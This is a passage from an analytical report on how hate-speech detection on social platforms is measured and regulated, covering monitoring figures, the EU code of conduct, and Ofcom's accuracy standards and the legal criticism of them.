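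Outside monitors publish figures on hate speech, mostly about posts that platforms left up. The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH)'s *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) found that YouTube had not removed 73.1% of the content reported to it, compared with 60.8% for Instagram and 39.6% for Facebook. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations reported through special channels, while ordinary users waited a median of 41 days for Facebook to assess a report.

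Davies (2026) reports a similar result from Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms. The centre sided against the platform in 70% of about 1,400 cases over alleged hate speech that had been left up. The figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't show how often platforms miss hate speech in general. But together, these reports put pressure on platforms to remove more, and no comparable count shows how often they remove harmless posts as hate speech.

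Twelve platforms have signed an EU code of conduct on illegal hate speech, and the European Commission publishes separate reports under it. Independent auditors check every year whether the seven largest signatories keep their commitments. The code would be a natural place to require platforms to report precision for hate speech alone.

### British accuracy standards that leave out hate speech

The DSA prohibits governments from making platforms monitor everything their users post. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets Ofcom order a company to use a particular detection technology. The technology must first be accredited against minimum accuracy standards, which the government sets on Ofcom's advice.

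This power covers only terrorism and child sexual abuse, as Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) explains. The standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools, according to Martin's *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (2026). The standards don't protect someone whose post a hate-speech classifier wrongly flags, whatever scores they require. They could matter for a detector of jihadist tweets like the Antwerp one, but only if it looked for illegal terrorist content.

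Ofcom's other, broader plan, proposed in June 2025, would require larger platforms to find out whether suitable software existed to detect fraud, child abuse images, grooming and the encouragement of suicide, and to use it if so. Hate speech wasn't on this list either. The software would have to strike an "appropriate balance between precision and recall". In choosing that balance, platforms would have to consider how common the illegal content was, what share of flags were false, and how well they could identify the false ones.

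The internet lawyer Graham Smith objected in *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, that these were only factors to consider. Ofcom didn't specify how many false positives were too many or what share of flags a person had to review. Two similar platforms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much lawful speech they may remove. Ofcom had acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services.

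Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a restriction on speech must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee its effects. Smith argues that users can't foresee whether a lawful post will be removed if each platform picks its own error rate. A court would also have to decide whether the restriction is proportionate, and Smith doubts that anyone can judge this without knowing the level of false positives. He adds that software has only the post and some data from the platform, which often leave out the facts that make a statement illegal.

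The review of flagged posts doesn't remove his concern, because a second program could do part of the review. Ofcom's draft also treated a flag as a reason to suspect that a post was illegal. The Act sets a higher standard, "reasonable grounds to infer", for deciding that a post is illegal, but neither standard is defined as a probability.

Smith concedes that Ofcom is in a difficult position because it must avoid prescribing technology in too much detail. A single number for all platforms would be a poor rule. A fixed minimum precision would still allow bad removals near the threshold, and a fixed minimum recall would force a platform with little illegal content to remove many harmless posts. But Ofcom could require each platform to publish its threshold for each type of harm and the precision of flags just above it, measured on live posts. Users and courts could then see how each platform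 had weighed wrongful removals against missed illegal posts, and platforms could still weigh them differently.

Ofcom's final version, published on 16 November 2026, is much narrower. Large platforms must look for previously unknown child abuse images in content that users share publicly. Martin reports that Ofcom dropped automatic detection of fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images. According to Murray's ministerial statement, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), the measures also include matching content against databases of known terrorist material. If Parliament doesn't object, the rules take effect in February 2027.

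One part of the package does cover hate speech. It requires platforms to keep suspected hate content, along with suspected terrorist, suicide and self-harm content, out of children's recommended feeds. For illegal content, Murray describes this as protection while the platform assesses the post. This fits the rule of weighing errors by the harm they do, because temporarily withholding a post from some feeds does less harm than deleting it. The harm to the post's author still depends on how quickly the platform assesses the post and how many harmless posts are awaiting assessment.

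In an older code, Ofcom asks platforms to set their own targets for the accuracy of moderation decisions about illegal content, which can include hate speech, and to balance accuracy against speed. Ofcom also receives quarterly reports from X on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. X submitted the first in October 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). The aim is to make sure that X acts on user reports, which mainly addresses missed hate speech.

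British critics disagree about which error is the bigger problem. Smith (2026) notes in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that supporters of the Act find its enforcement too cautious, while opponents complain that its design leads to the removal of too much content. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on extending automatic detection to more kinds of harm. If these include hate speech, Ofcom will have to decide whether an "appropriate balance" is a precise enough standard for content that trained labellers often disagree about.
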